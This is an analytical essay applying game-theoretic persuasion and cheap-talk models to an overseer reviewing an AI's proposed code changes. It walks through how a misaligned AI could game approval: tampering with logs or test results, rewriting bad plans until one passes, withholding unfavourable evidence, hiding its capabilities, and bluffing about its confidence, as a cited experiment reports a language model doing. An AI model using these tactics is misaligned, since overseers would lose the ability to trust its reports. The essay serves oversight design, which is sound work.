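In the earlier example, the AI alone knows a project's right budget and always wants d more than that. Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a sender can credibly report only a range. We assume each party loses the square of the distance between the budget that is set and the one it prefers.

The widths of the ranges follow from what happens at a boundary. An overseer who hears a range sets the budget at its midpoint. Suppose two neighbouring ranges meet at x, the lower one w wide and the upper one v wide. The overseer would then set either x − w/2 or x + v/2. If the right budget is exactly x, the AI wants x + d, and the two budgets must be equally far from that, or the AI would gain by moving the boundary. This requires v = w + 4d, so each range is 4d wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the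 lowest is w wide, their widths add up to Nw + 2dN(N − 1). Together they must cover the line from 0 to 1, which leaves a positive width for the lowest range only if

2dN(N − 1) < 1.

This is where the limit on the number of ranges in the budget example comes from.

With d = 0.05, the three ranges are 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1, and the overseer budgets 0.07, 0.3 and 0.73 respectively. If a project needs 0.45, the AI would like 0.5. It truthfully reports the middle range, because 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than 0.73 is. Coarse messages are credible because a false one would push the budget too far from what the AI wants. The lowest range, where the AI admits that a project needs little, is the narrowest. From d = 0.25 upward, only one range is left, and the overseer budgets 0.5 for every project.

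With three ranges, the overseer's average squared error is 0.016, against 0.083 with no information. If the overseer let the AI set the budget instead, the error would always be 0.05, which gives a squared error of 0.0025. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) recounts Wouter Dessein's 2002 proof that, in this model, the overseer does better by handing over the decision than by listening whenever the messages carry any information. But the overseer has to know d to use this result, and someone who could be sure that an AI's aims were off by only 0.05 would have little need to oversee it.

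### An AI that wants only a yes

In the budget example, the AI and the overseer share some interests, since both want more spent on projects that need more. An AI that wants its plan approved whatever the facts has no such shared interest with the overseer. If some of its messages won approval more often than others, it would always send the most successful one, whether the plan was good or bad. In equilibrium, therefore, all the messages it uses must have the same chance of winning approval.

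Posteriors must also average to the prior. If the prior is below the threshold, at least one message leaves the overseer's belief no higher than the prior, and the overseer refuses after hearing it. Every other message must then lead to refusal too. With a prior of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.75, the payment engineer refuses the change whatever the AI writes, as they would have with no message. By the same reasoning, if the prior were above the threshold, the engineer would approve whatever the AI writes, and would also have approved with no message.

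Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, prove the general result for any sender who cares only about the receiver's decision. The string stretched over the graph of the AI's payoff illustrates it. A sender with commitment can use sloping sections of the string, but a sender who can only talk is limited to flat ones, because every message it sends must give it the same payoff. In the payment example, the string's height at a prior of 0.4 is 0.53 with commitment and 0 without it.

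The AI's statements can again influence the overseer when the choice is more than yes or no. Suppose the AI offers three versions of the payment change, each good with probability 0.4 independently of the others, and the engineer can adopt at most one. If the AI wants one of them adopted and does not care which, it has no reason to lie about which is best. At least one of the three is good with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78, so the engineer should adopt the version the AI names. Lipnowski and Ravid study a seller of many products in a similar position, and find that the seller can do no better by talk than to tell the buyer which product is best.

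If the adviser has a favourite, its praise for that favourite loses value. In another of their examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will adopt a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The think tank gains 2 if the lawmaker adopts the second reform, 1 if the first and 0 if neither. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, it would always recommend the second. In equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good, and also a third of the time when it is not. The lawmaker is then only 75% confident in that recommendation and follows it half the time. A recommendation of the first reform goes against the think tank's known preference and is certain to be right, so the lawmaker always follows it. Both recommendations are therefore worth 1 to the think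 tank on average.

### Partial credibility

An AI's reports often come from a test system that it probably, but not certainly, cannot influence. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model this case with a parameter χ, called *credibility*. The sender announces an information policy. With probability χ, the message follows that policy. Otherwise, the sender sees the facts and secretly chooses the message. The receiver knows χ but cannot tell which of the two happened. For an AI, 1 − χ would include the chance that it can edit a log or replace an unfavourable result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that the receiver may also doubt a report when nobody has altered the announced test, because the sender may have run further tests in secret.

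In the main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and values a large investment at 2, a small one at 1 and none at 0. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, the firm earns 1 from a large investment and 3/4 from a small one. In a bad economy, it loses 1 from a large investment and 1/4 from a small one. It therefore makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small one if the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none if it is below 1/4. With no information, the firm makes a small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

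The leader commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best choice is a report that is right three times out of four. A favourable report raises the probability of a good economy to 3/4, and the firm invests heavily. An unfavourable one lowers it to 1/4, and the firm still invests a little. Investment averages 1.5, but the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

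If credibility is 2/3, the same report no longer works. If the firm trusted favourable reports, the leader would send one whenever possible, and the probability of a good economy after a favourable report would be only 5/8. The leader does better to commission a report that is always accurate. In a third of bad economies, the leader still replaces the unfavourable report with a favourable one, so the probability of a good economy after a favourable report is again 3/4. Two reports in three are favourable, and the firm makes a large investment after those and none after the rest. Average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

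If credibility is any lower, even a perfectly truthful official report leaves the probability after favourable news below 3/4, so the leader can do no better than conveying no information. Investment drops to 1 and the firm's profit returns to 1/4.

| Credibility, χ | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 to 1 | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |

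The firm learns more from a less trusted leader because the leader has to report more bad news for its good news to be believed. Under full credibility, the unfavourable report is vague enough to keep the firm investing a little. At a credibility of 2/3, the leader has to give up that vagueness to keep the favourable report convincing. Lipnowski and colleagues call this *productive mistrust*. An overseer who can choose between full deployment, a limited trial and refusal may be in the firm's position. But the effect occurs only if the sender's unfavourable report leaves out information under full credibility. When the overseer can only approve or refuse, the AI's best policy already reveals that every refused plan is bad, so the overseer learns nothing more when the AI is less trusted.

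Sudden collapses like the one below 2/3 are common in their model but rarely occur at full credibility, so a slight doubt about commitment usually does little harm. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) describe an exception in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*. A judge considers life imprisonment and execution equally fitting for the guilty, while the prosecutor would rather see an acquittal than an execution. No evidence can make the judge prefer one punishment to the other, so a prosecutor who expects the judge to choose execution does best to present no evidence.

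### The critical credibility for a yes or no

The following calculation applies the 2022 model to an overseer who can only approve or refuse, and is not the economists' own. Suppose the prior p is below the threshold t. Whenever the AI can interfere, it sends the message that wins approval, so at least a share 1 − χ of bad plans receive that message, however strict the official test is. To keep the message as persuasive as possible, the AI can announce a test that passes every good plan and no bad ones. After a pass, the probability that the plan is good is then

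p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − χ)).

The overseer approves only if this is at least t, which requires χ to be at least

χ* = 1 − p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)).

For the prosecutor, with p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, χ* is 4/7, or about 0.57. For the payment engineer, with p = 0.4 and t = 0.75, it is 0.78. The fraction subtracted from 1 is the share of bad plans that a fully committed AI would pass, which was 3/7 in the courtroom and 22% in the payment example. The AI can reach that share through a lenient test or through interference. In the payment example, if χ is 0.9, interference passes 10% of bad changes, so the AI announces a test that passes only 13.6% of the rest, which keeps the total at 22%.

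The posterior after an approval therefore stays at t from full credibility down to χ*. Throughout that range, the AI's approval rate does not change and the engineer gains nothing from its reports. Below χ*, no test is strict enough to offset the interference. If χ is 0.75, 15 bad changes in every hundred pass even the strictest test, along with the 40 good ones. Only 73% of the passes are good, so a well-informed engineer refuses them all, and the AI's approval rate falls from 53% to zero. An AI that wants approvals thus has a reason to accept enough outside control to reach χ*, but no reason to accept more.

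An overseer who overestimates the AI's credibility, χ, keeps approving changes. Suppose the engineer believes that χ is 0.9 but it is really 0.6, and the AI announces the test that suits a credibility of 0.9. The engineer expects to approve 13 bad changes in every hundred proposals but approves 29, and only 58% of the approved changes are good. If a good change counts as 1 and a bad one as −3, the engineer ends up 47 points worse off per hundred proposals than if they had refused everything. Each approval looks as sound as before, but the engineer could detect the problem from the approval rate, which is 69%, well above the ceiling of 53%.

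Average credibility can also mislead. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their model to let credibility depend on the facts. In that version, if the overseer can only approve or reject, only credibility on bad changes matters, since good ones would have passed anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 reports concern bad changes, and the AI tampers with 15 of the 100. Its average credibility is 0.85, above 0.78. But if all 15 concern bad changes, the AI has tampered with a quarter of those 60, and its credibility on bad changes is 0.75, below 0.78. A random audit that finds most reports untouched could miss this.

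A record of past cases is a better check. Zhang and Li observe that only the binding part of a policy can produce recommendations that the sender would not choose freely. An AI that wants approval would never choose to send a failing report, so every failing report must come from the part it does not control. The share of bad plans that received failing reports is therefore a lower limit on credibility for bad plans. The payment engineer needs that share to be at least 78%, and does not have to find out how many of the other bad plans passed because of leniency and how many because of interference.

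The same formula applies when the overseer has no test and hopes that the AI is honest. If aligned AIs report truthfully and misaligned ones call every plan good, the prior λ that the AI is aligned replaces χ. An engineer who starts at λ = 0.8 is then right to approve the changes the AI recommends. But an approval also lowers the probability that the AI is aligned from 0.8 to 0.62, because an aligned AI would recommend only 40 changes in a hundred and a misaligned one would recommend all of them.

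When interests conflict less starkly, any level of partial credibility can help. Lipnowski and colleagues report Daehong Min's 2021 result that, in Crawford and Sobel's budget model, both parties are better off with a small chance of commitment than with none.

### When only the pass rate is visible

An engineer may be able to count how many changes the AI passes without seeing how it decides which ones to pass. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask when such a count can replace commitment. They call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain by changing which cases get which message while keeping the number of each message the same.

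Suppose a used-car seller faces the prosecutor's numbers, with 30 good cars and 70 bad ones in every hundred. With full commitment, the seller would pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Each sale is worth 2 to the seller, an unsold good car is worth 1, and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. Once buyers trust the passes, the seller can fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. Buyers still see 60 passes, but the seller now keeps the 30 good cars. Buyers who foresee this ignore the passes, and no car sells.

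The same numbers can give the opposite result for a school that grades its students. If the school gains 2 from placing an able student and 1 from placing a weaker one, it would lose by swapping their grades, so employers can trust the grades as announced.

If the sender's payoff does not depend on the facts, a swap gains nothing, and Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible. For an AI that wants only approvals, a visible pass rate could then substitute for commitment. This support is fragile because such an AI also loses nothing by swapping. An AI that wants to get one particular fault through, such as a back door into the payment system, is closer to the car seller. It values approval of a bad change more than approval of a good one, and its pass rate could match the announcement exactly while the wrong changes passed. To detect this, the engineer would have to check some of the passed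 changes as well as count them.

### When lying has a cost

Kartik's model keeps the budget problem but penalises false claims. The sender's payoff falls by k times the square of the difference between the claimed figure and the true one. This loss could come from random audits with penalties, the work of faking evidence or an aversion to lying. For an AI, the closest counterpart is probably training that penalises false statements when someone catches them.

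Even when lying has a high cost, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver allows for this, so a sender who told the truth would be taken to have a lower figure than it does. No claim can exceed 1, so senders with high figures all claim 1. In Kartik's equations with a bias of 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and k = 1, an AI whose project needs 0.3 claims 0.52, and the overseer correctly infers 0.3. The overseer can recover every figure below about 0.66. AIs whose projects need more than that all claim 1, and the overseer gives each of them 0.83.

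The AI can therefore convey some information at biases up to k + 1/4, compared with 1/4 when there is no penalty for lying. The penalty also reverses Dessein's advice to let the AI decide. In Kartik's numerical results, once k is at least 1/4, listening to the AI is better than letting it decide, whatever its bias.

An overseer in this model has to know how much the AI exaggerates. One who took the claim of 0.52 literally would overspend by 0.22, almost as much as the AI wanted. The overseer also needs k to reflect a penalty the AI really faces. In a yes-or-no decision where approval is worth 1 to the AI and audits catch one false report in twenty, the penalty has to be worth more than 20 to deter false reports. With a smaller penalty, the AI does best by calling every bad plan good.

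### Reputation

An AI that expects to seek approval again risks its future credibility if it misleads the overseer today. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a long-lived sender who can only talk and a series of receivers who each decide once. The sender is believable only because it cares about its future credibility. Best and Quigley find that a patient sender can do as well as one that can commit to a policy only if receivers can monitor past accuracy perfectly and the best policy under commitment involves no randomness.

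In the payment example, a breach is harder to detect when the AI's policy is random. If the policy is to pass changes whose only faults concern refunds, a passed change with any other fault proves that the AI broke it. But if the policy is to pass 22% of bad changes at random, no single bad change proves anything. To hold the AI to that policy, overseers would have to withdraw their trust after some of these passes, even when the AI had followed it. The journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that coarse public statistics about past accuracy, like those on many websites, can avoid these wasted punishments. The AI can then do as well as it would have with commitment. This mainly benefits the AI, since a yes-or-no overseer gains nothing under the AI's best committed policy.

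Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model the reputation of an AI agent that reports its confidence before a user decides whether to give it a task. The agent earns a fee for every task it receives, whether or not it succeeds. It may be honest or strategic, and more or less able, and the user does not know which. The user sees outcomes only for tasks they hand over, so an agent that dissuades the user from giving it a task also avoids a possible failure on its record.

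Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, they would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck. Bluffing would then not hurt the agent's reputation, so a strategic agent would bluff. If its reputation can survive a failure, the agent claims high confidence on every task, however much it cares about the future. If one failure would destroy the user's trust, a patient agent bluffs on only some of the hard tasks. It bluffs more often the more the user trusts its honesty and ability, because a trusting user more readily excuses a failure. A good reputation can therefore make the next confident report less informative.

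Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true probability that it would succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. The likelihood ratio of a confident report was therefore about 1.8, enough to raise a user's confidence that the model would probably complete the task from 50% to 64%. In cases where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%. It underestimated how likely the user was to hand over the task and how safe its reputation was. The experiment assigned the model its incentives, so the result shows how a model responds to such incentives but not how often models in ordinary use have them.

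The distortion persisted on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers just asked for its confidence, and by 19 points in the game. When it reported confidence of 0.9 or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the first experiment, a user who takes the model's reports at face value loses 68% of what they would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model distorts its reports could recover less than a third of that loss. The rest cannot be recovered because the model makes the same confident claim about tasks it will probably complete and tasks it will probably fail, so the user cannot tell which are which.

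## What the overseer believed beforehand

When an AI commits to a known information policy and wants only approval, the overseer's prior and threshold determine how much evidence that approval provides. As the payment example showed, such an AI wins approval for every good plan and for a share p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)) of the bad ones. Dividing 1 by that share gives the likelihood ratio for the plan, which is how many times more likely a good plan is to win approval than a bad one. This differs from the ratio a/b, which compares aligned AIs with misaligned ones.

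| Prior, p | Threshold, t | Approval rate | Share of bad plans approved | Likelihood ratio, good plan against bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 14% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 5% | 21 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |

As long as the prior is below the threshold, the ratio equals the odds at the threshold divided by the odds at the prior, because the AI provides just enough evidence to move the overseer from the prior to the threshold. With a prior of 0.3, the ratio is therefore nine times as high for a threshold of 0.9 as for a threshold of 0.5. The overseer in the fourth row is almost convinced beforehand, so a test that four in five bad plans also pass is enough to persuade them.

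If an overseer already trusts the AI enough to approve without any report, the AI reveals nothing. This is the case in the last row, where 40 of every 100 approved plans are bad.

### Trust that builds up

Kamenica and Gentzkow model a single decision, but most overseers review one plan after another and see how some of them turn out. Suppose the payment engineer thinks the AI is equally likely to be strong, with 80% of its changes good, or weak, with 20% good. The engineer's prior that the first change is good is then 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75, so the AI has to offer a test. If the change goes live and works, the engineer should expect the next one to be good with probability 0.68. After a second success, the probability rises to 0.76, which is above the threshold, so an AI that considers one change at a time has no reason to test the third.

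If the third change failed, the engineer's expectation would drop back to 0.68 and the AI would have to offer tests again. The problem therefore corrects itself when bad changes fail quickly. But if a fault in refunds shows up only at the end of the quarter, an engineer who counts each week without a failure as a success will grow more confident all quarter without any evidence.

Approvals alone cannot push a careful engineer past the threshold. Each approval leaves the engineer's belief about that change at 0.75, and one change is only partial evidence about the next. In this example, the first approval raises the expected quality of the next change from 0.5 to 0.59. Further approvals bring it closer to 0.75 without ever reaching it.

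In the original example, 40% of the AI's changes are good, but 75% of the approved ones are, because the test removes most of the bad ones. A less careful engineer might mistake 75% for the share of good changes among all the AI's proposals, and would then start approving them without a test. If a good change counts as 1 and a bad one as −3, the engineer's payoff per hundred proposals would drop from zero to −140.

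### A stricter bar than the overseer needs

An overseer can keep getting evidence by committing to a bar above the threshold. We saw that a bar of 0.95 gives the payment engineer a gain of about 34 per hundred proposals, compared with 40 for full disclosure. A much smaller increase, to 0.86, still gives a gain of 20, because the AI's best test then passes the 40 good changes and 6.7 bad ones. The AI's approval rate falls only from 53% to 47%, so it still does better by meeting the bar than by having every change refused.

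The bar also has to be higher than the probability the engineer already assigns to a change being good. Suppose the AI improves until 80% of its changes are good. Without a bar, the engineer approves everything and gains 20 per hundred changes. A bar of 0.78 makes no difference, because the AI can meet it by saying nothing. With a bar of 0.95, the engineer approves 80 good changes and 4.2 bad ones, and the gain rises to 67. The engineer should therefore raise the bar as they come to trust the AI more, although it is tempting to review a system less strictly once it has a good record.

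The engineer will still be tempted to approve changes that reach 0.75 but fall short of the bar, and an AI that expects this will go back to aiming for 0.75. The company could have its build system block any change without the required tests. It could also give the decision to a security reviewer who loses nineteen times as much from a bad change as they gain from a good one. This reviewer's own threshold is 0.95, so they have no reason to approve anything below that.

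A bar can also be too high for the available evidence. In the first example, passing the honest test raised the engineer's belief only to 0.86. If that were the only test, an engineer committed to a bar of 0.95 would refuse every change and lose the test's benefit of 18 per hundred.

### When the AI and the overseer disagree

So far, the AI and the overseer have shared a prior. Suppose instead that 40% of changes are good but the engineer believes only 20% are, and the AI knows this. To convince this engineer, the AI can let through only one in twelve of the bad changes. Per hundred changes, the engineer then approves 40 good ones and 5 bad ones, and gains 25 instead of nothing. The engineer's undue pessimism has the same effect as a stricter standard, and they aren't tempted to relax it because each change that passes seems to them only just good enough.

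Too much optimism has the opposite effect. If the engineer believed that 60% of changes were good, the AI could choose a test that passes half of the bad ones. The engineer would then approve 30 bad changes along with the 40 good ones and lose 50. In this yes-or-no case, the AI's own opinion of its changes does not affect which test it chooses.

The sender's opinion matters more when the receiver decides how much to do. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender and a receiver who know that they disagree about the facts but agree about how any test works. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05,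 so the politician expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, and expects 1.7.

The politician would not want to reveal the exact benefit, because they expect this to lower the bureaucrat's average effort to 1.1. They do best with a pilot study that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat thinks 2 is much more likely than 1, and effort rises to 1.83. The politician gives the second result a 90% chance and expects average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it only a 60% chance and expects their effort to stay at 1.7 on average. The politician favors the pilot because they believe the second result would usually mean a benefit of 1, and so expect it to mislead the bureaucrat.

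Alonso and Câmara show that when there are at least three possible states and the receiver's action varies smoothly with their estimate, some test benefits the sender for almost any pair of priors. This holds even if the sender would reveal nothing under a shared prior, and even if the sender wants the receiver to do as badly as possible. An overseer therefore shouldn't take an AI's offer of a test as a sign that it shares their aims.

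Disagreement can also lead to full disclosure. Alonso and Câmara find that a sender whose payoff is proportional to the receiver's estimate reveals everything exactly when it is more optimistic than the receiver in a strong sense. The ratio of the sender's probability to the receiver's must never fall from one state to the next better one. A sceptical overseer can therefore get full information from an AI that expects the facts to support it. When the overseer is the more optimistic party, as the bureaucrat was, the AI prefers a partial test.

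What a partial test omits can be revealing. Alonso and Câmara describe trials of body cameras by some American police departments. The designers of the trials wanted legislators to approve a set of rules that let officers watch the video before writing their reports, which critics thought would influence the reports. The designers could have had some officers write their reports before watching the video, at no extra cost, but they let every officer watch it first. Similarly, an overseer could ask which easy and obvious comparison an AI's test left out.

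### When the AI does not know the overseer's standard

An overseer may also have information or standards that the AI cannot see. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their method still works when the AI averages over what the overseer might know. But an overseer who approves then need not be exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting, so the overseer may gain from the AI's test.

Suppose the payment engineer is either lenient, with a threshold of 0.5, or strict, with a threshold of 0.9, and only the engineer knows which. With a prior of 0.4, the AI can aim for 0.5 and pass 80 changes per hundred, which only a lenient engineer would approve, or aim for 0.9 and pass about 44, which either would approve. Aiming for 0.9 is better for the AI if the chance that the engineer is lenient is below five in nine. A lenient engineer then approves 40 good changes and only 4.4 bad ones, just as a strict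 one would. If the chance is higher, the AI aims for 0.5, and a strict engineer refuses everything. Hiding the threshold therefore makes a lenient engineer's approvals more informative only if the AI thinks the engineer may well be strict.

The AI might ask the engineer about their standards and adjust its report to the answer. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves that a sender gains nothing by doing this when the receiver has two actions and payoffs are linear in the state, because receivers will misstate their standards if that gets them better information. The result can fail when the receiver has more than two actions. An AI with a log of the engineer's past decisions may already know their standard, in which case it would still tailor its report to it.

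For many common distributions of standards, including the bell curve, the best policy in their model is to report the exact quality of every plan below some cutoff and group together all the plans above it. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cutoff is 0.6, the overseer learns the exact quality of a plan that scores 0.35. But a plan that scores 0.65 gets the same "pass" as one that scores 0.95, and the overseer knows only that passes average 0.8.

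Kolotilin and colleagues show that the cutoff rises, and the sender reveals more, when receivers become more reluctant or when the sender cares more about the receivers' welfare. They apply the model to government censorship of the press and find that the government censors more when public opinion shifts in its favour. An AI whose overseers become easier to please has the same reason to reveal less.

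### When the overseer may learn more later

An AI may also be unsure what else the overseer will learn. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a sender that considers only the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, then picks the one that works best if its own expectations are right.

A policy that leaves the overseer exactly at the approval threshold guarantees the AI almost no approvals in the worst case. Suppose the AI's test brings the payment engineer's belief that a change is good to the threshold of 0.75, and a hostile colleague then runs a further check that occasionally proves a change good and is otherwise inconclusive. An inconclusive result lowers the engineer's belief to just below 0.75, so they refuse. The colleague can make the proofs, and therefore the approvals, as rare as they like. Revealing everything guarantees the AI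 40 approvals per hundred, because the colleague then has nothing to add.

Dworczak and Pavan prove that full disclosure is the only policy that meets their standard in the prosecutor's original problem. Their proof doesn't depend on the prior, so the result also applies to an overseer who already trusts the AI. If 80% of changes are good and the AI reveals nothing, the engineer will approve all of them unless someone else provides information. But a hostile colleague could prove one change in five good and leave the rest with just under a 0.75 chance of being good, which is too low for approval. The engineer would then approve only about 20% of changes, whereas full disclosure guarantees 80%.

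With more than two states, a cautious sender may still withhold some information. In another of their examples, a defendant may be innocent, guilty of a misdemeanor or guilty of a felony. The cautious prosecutor always reveals innocence but does not reveal which crime a guilty defendant committed, because further information about the crime cannot lower the average sentence below what full disclosure would give.

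All this holds only if the AI puts the worst case first and considers any later disclosure possible. In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Hu and Weng (2018) also find that full disclosure is best for a cautious sender who knows nothing about the receiver's private information. But Dworczak and Pavan note that Hu and Weng found the usual policy stays roughly as good when the sender is only slightly uncertain. An occasional second review that the AI can predict is therefore unlikely to make it reveal everything.

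Other kinds of ignorance can make the AI's reports worse. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) considers a sender who does not know the receiver's prior. This sender hedges by winning approval in more states than usual, but with a lower probability, and knowing even less about the prior can hurt both parties. Better outside information can also hurt the receiver, because in some disclosure games it leads senders to reveal less (*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*).

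### When the prior decides

An approval rate that stays the same when the evidence changes is the clearest sign that approvals rest on the overseer's prior. Suppose the AI cuts its test suite from forty tests to ten and the engineer still approves 95% of its changes. Either the thirty missing tests gave the engineer little information, or the engineer was not relying on the tests. To find out which, the engineer could take a random sample of changes and record a provisional decision on each before opening the AI's report. If the report almost never changes the decision, the approvals mostly reflect what the engineer already believed.

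Such approvals may still be correct. An engineer with good grounds for a prior of 0.95 is right to approve without a test. But it is a mistake to count the approval as further evidence. Suppose a manager thinks a change has a 0.3 chance of being good, then hears that an engineer with a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 has approved it. This engineer would have approved the change whatever its quality, so the approval alone should not change the manager's estimate. The manager would learn more by asking why the engineer's prior was 0.6.

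## When the AI can do more than the overseer can check

So far, the payment engineer has known how the AI produced its evidence, or at least how likely it was to interfere. This is harder to know when the AI is much more capable than the engineer. The AI may search through more tests and drafts than the engineer can count, know facts the engineer cannot observe, or influence how the engineer reasons. These advantages all make it easier for a bad plan to win approval, but they require different defences.

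### Evidence the AI can hold back

The overseer's suspicion of silence can be enough to make an AI disclose all its verifiable evidence, as in the example of safety grades from 1 to 4. Economists call this *unraveling*. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing that unraveling breaks down when the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any evidence.

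Suppose the AI can prove its grade only half the time. Without proof, it has to stay silent whatever its grade, so an overseer who hears nothing should expect an average grade of 2.17. An AI that can prove a 2 therefore does better by staying silent, and only an AI that can prove a 3 or 4 discloses its grade. If the AI had proof nine times in ten, the overseer should expect an average of 1.46 from a silent AI, and only an AI with a 1 would withhold its proof.

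An engineer who sees no load test in the AI's report can't tell whether nobody ran one or it went badly. If a build log lists every test run, whether it passed or failed, the engineer can conclude that any listed test missing from the report went badly.

Requiring an AI to show only true evidence gives an overseer little protection when the AI has plenty to choose from. Haghtalab and colleagues study a sender who has many true data points but can share only one with a receiver. The sender cares about the truth but prefers a slightly different action than the receiver does. It almost certainly has a data point that would reveal the truth nearly exactly, yet it sends one close to the most extreme. The receiver corrects for this, so it is not misled on average, but extreme data points are a poor guide to the truth even after correction. When extreme values are fairly common, the receiver may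 learn more from a sender who shares the receiver's aims but has only one data point. An overseer might likewise get better advice from a weaker AI with trusted aims than from a stronger one whose aims are slightly off.

### One success from many tries

Search does the most damage when the overseer doesn't know about it. Suppose an overseer has the same prior (0.3) and threshold (0.5) as the judge, and checks each plan carefully once. Good plans always pass, and bad ones pass with probability 0.05. A pass should then raise the overseer's belief that the plan is good to 0.90.

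Now suppose the AI can predict the result of the look. It rewrites a bad plan up to k times and submits a version that will pass, if it finds one. If each version has an independent 5% chance, the bad plan gets through with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ, and the correct posterior after an approval is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)).

| Versions tried, k | Share of bad plans that pass | Approval rate | Posterior that an approved plan is good |
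|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 34% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 23% | 46% | 0.65 |
| 11 | 43% | 60% | 0.498 |
| 20 | 64% | 75% | 0.40 |
| 60 | 95% | 97% | 0.31 |

The overseer checks just as carefully in the last row as in the first, and an overseer who doesn't know about the search still assigns a probability of 0.90. With eleven or more versions, the overseer should refuse every plan. With sixty, an approval gives almost no new evidence.

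The overseer cannot see k but can see the approval rate. Because every good plan passes, the probability that an approved plan is good is 0.3 divided by that rate, so it falls below 0.5 exactly when the approval rate exceeds the ceiling p/t, which is 60% here. Stricter checking also helps, but it has to get stricter as the AI tries more versions. If the AI can try a thousand versions of a bad plan, holding the share of bad plans that pass to 5% requires each version to have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing.

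The table assumes that each rewrite has an independent chance of passing, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose half of the bad plans have a flaw that the overseer can see in every version, and the rest pass a single check 10% of the time. A single check still passes 5% of bad plans overall, but rewriting can never get more than half of them through, and the posterior never falls below 0.46. Running the code is therefore a more useful check than reading a description of it when the AI can keep rewriting until something passes, even if both checks catch 95% of bad plans on the first try.

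How large k can be depends on the resources each try takes. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats the search for a persuasive message as a computational problem, so its analysis covers both human and AI persuaders. On that view, the limit on k is the AI's computing budget, which an overseer seldom knows.

### An overseer who expects the search

An overseer who expects the AI to search for favorable results will discount the ones it shows, so the AI has to show stronger ones. Itai Arieli and Colin Stewart analyze this in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (revised November 2026). In their model, a sender designs and runs tests in private and discloses whichever results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run, but knows the probability of each number.

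In their first example, a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad and will buy if at least 75% confident that it is good. Suppose the seller can run ten tests on average. The seller does best with a test passed by every good product and only 4.8% of bad ones, repeating it as often as possible before showing the buyer one pass. If the test were run only once, a pass would justify a confidence of 95%. But a third of bad products pass at least once over all the repetitions, so the buyer's confidence is exactly 75%. The outcome is the same as if the seller had committed to one public test that a third of bad products pass.

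The same reasoning applies to the overseer in the table. If that overseer knew the AI could try sixty versions, the AI itself would want a stricter test, because it would need one that fewer than one bad version in a hundred passes. The overseer would not be fooled but would gain nothing, since approvals would still leave them exactly at the threshold.

This all depends on the overseer correctly estimating the amount of search. If the seller could run a hundred tests on average while the buyer believed the average was ten, five in six bad products would produce a pass, and the buyer's confidence after seeing a pass should be 55%. An overseer who judges a new AI by the speed of the last one could easily make this mistake, and an AI could cause it by hiding its abilities.

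If a sender sometimes cannot run any test, it can still do as well as it would with commitment only if, in every state, the chance of having no test is no greater than the chance of the worst outcome. In a yes-or-no review, the AI's best policy never leads the overseer to refuse a good plan, so even a tiny chance of having no test violates this condition. Some good plans then arrive without evidence, and the overseer refuses them.

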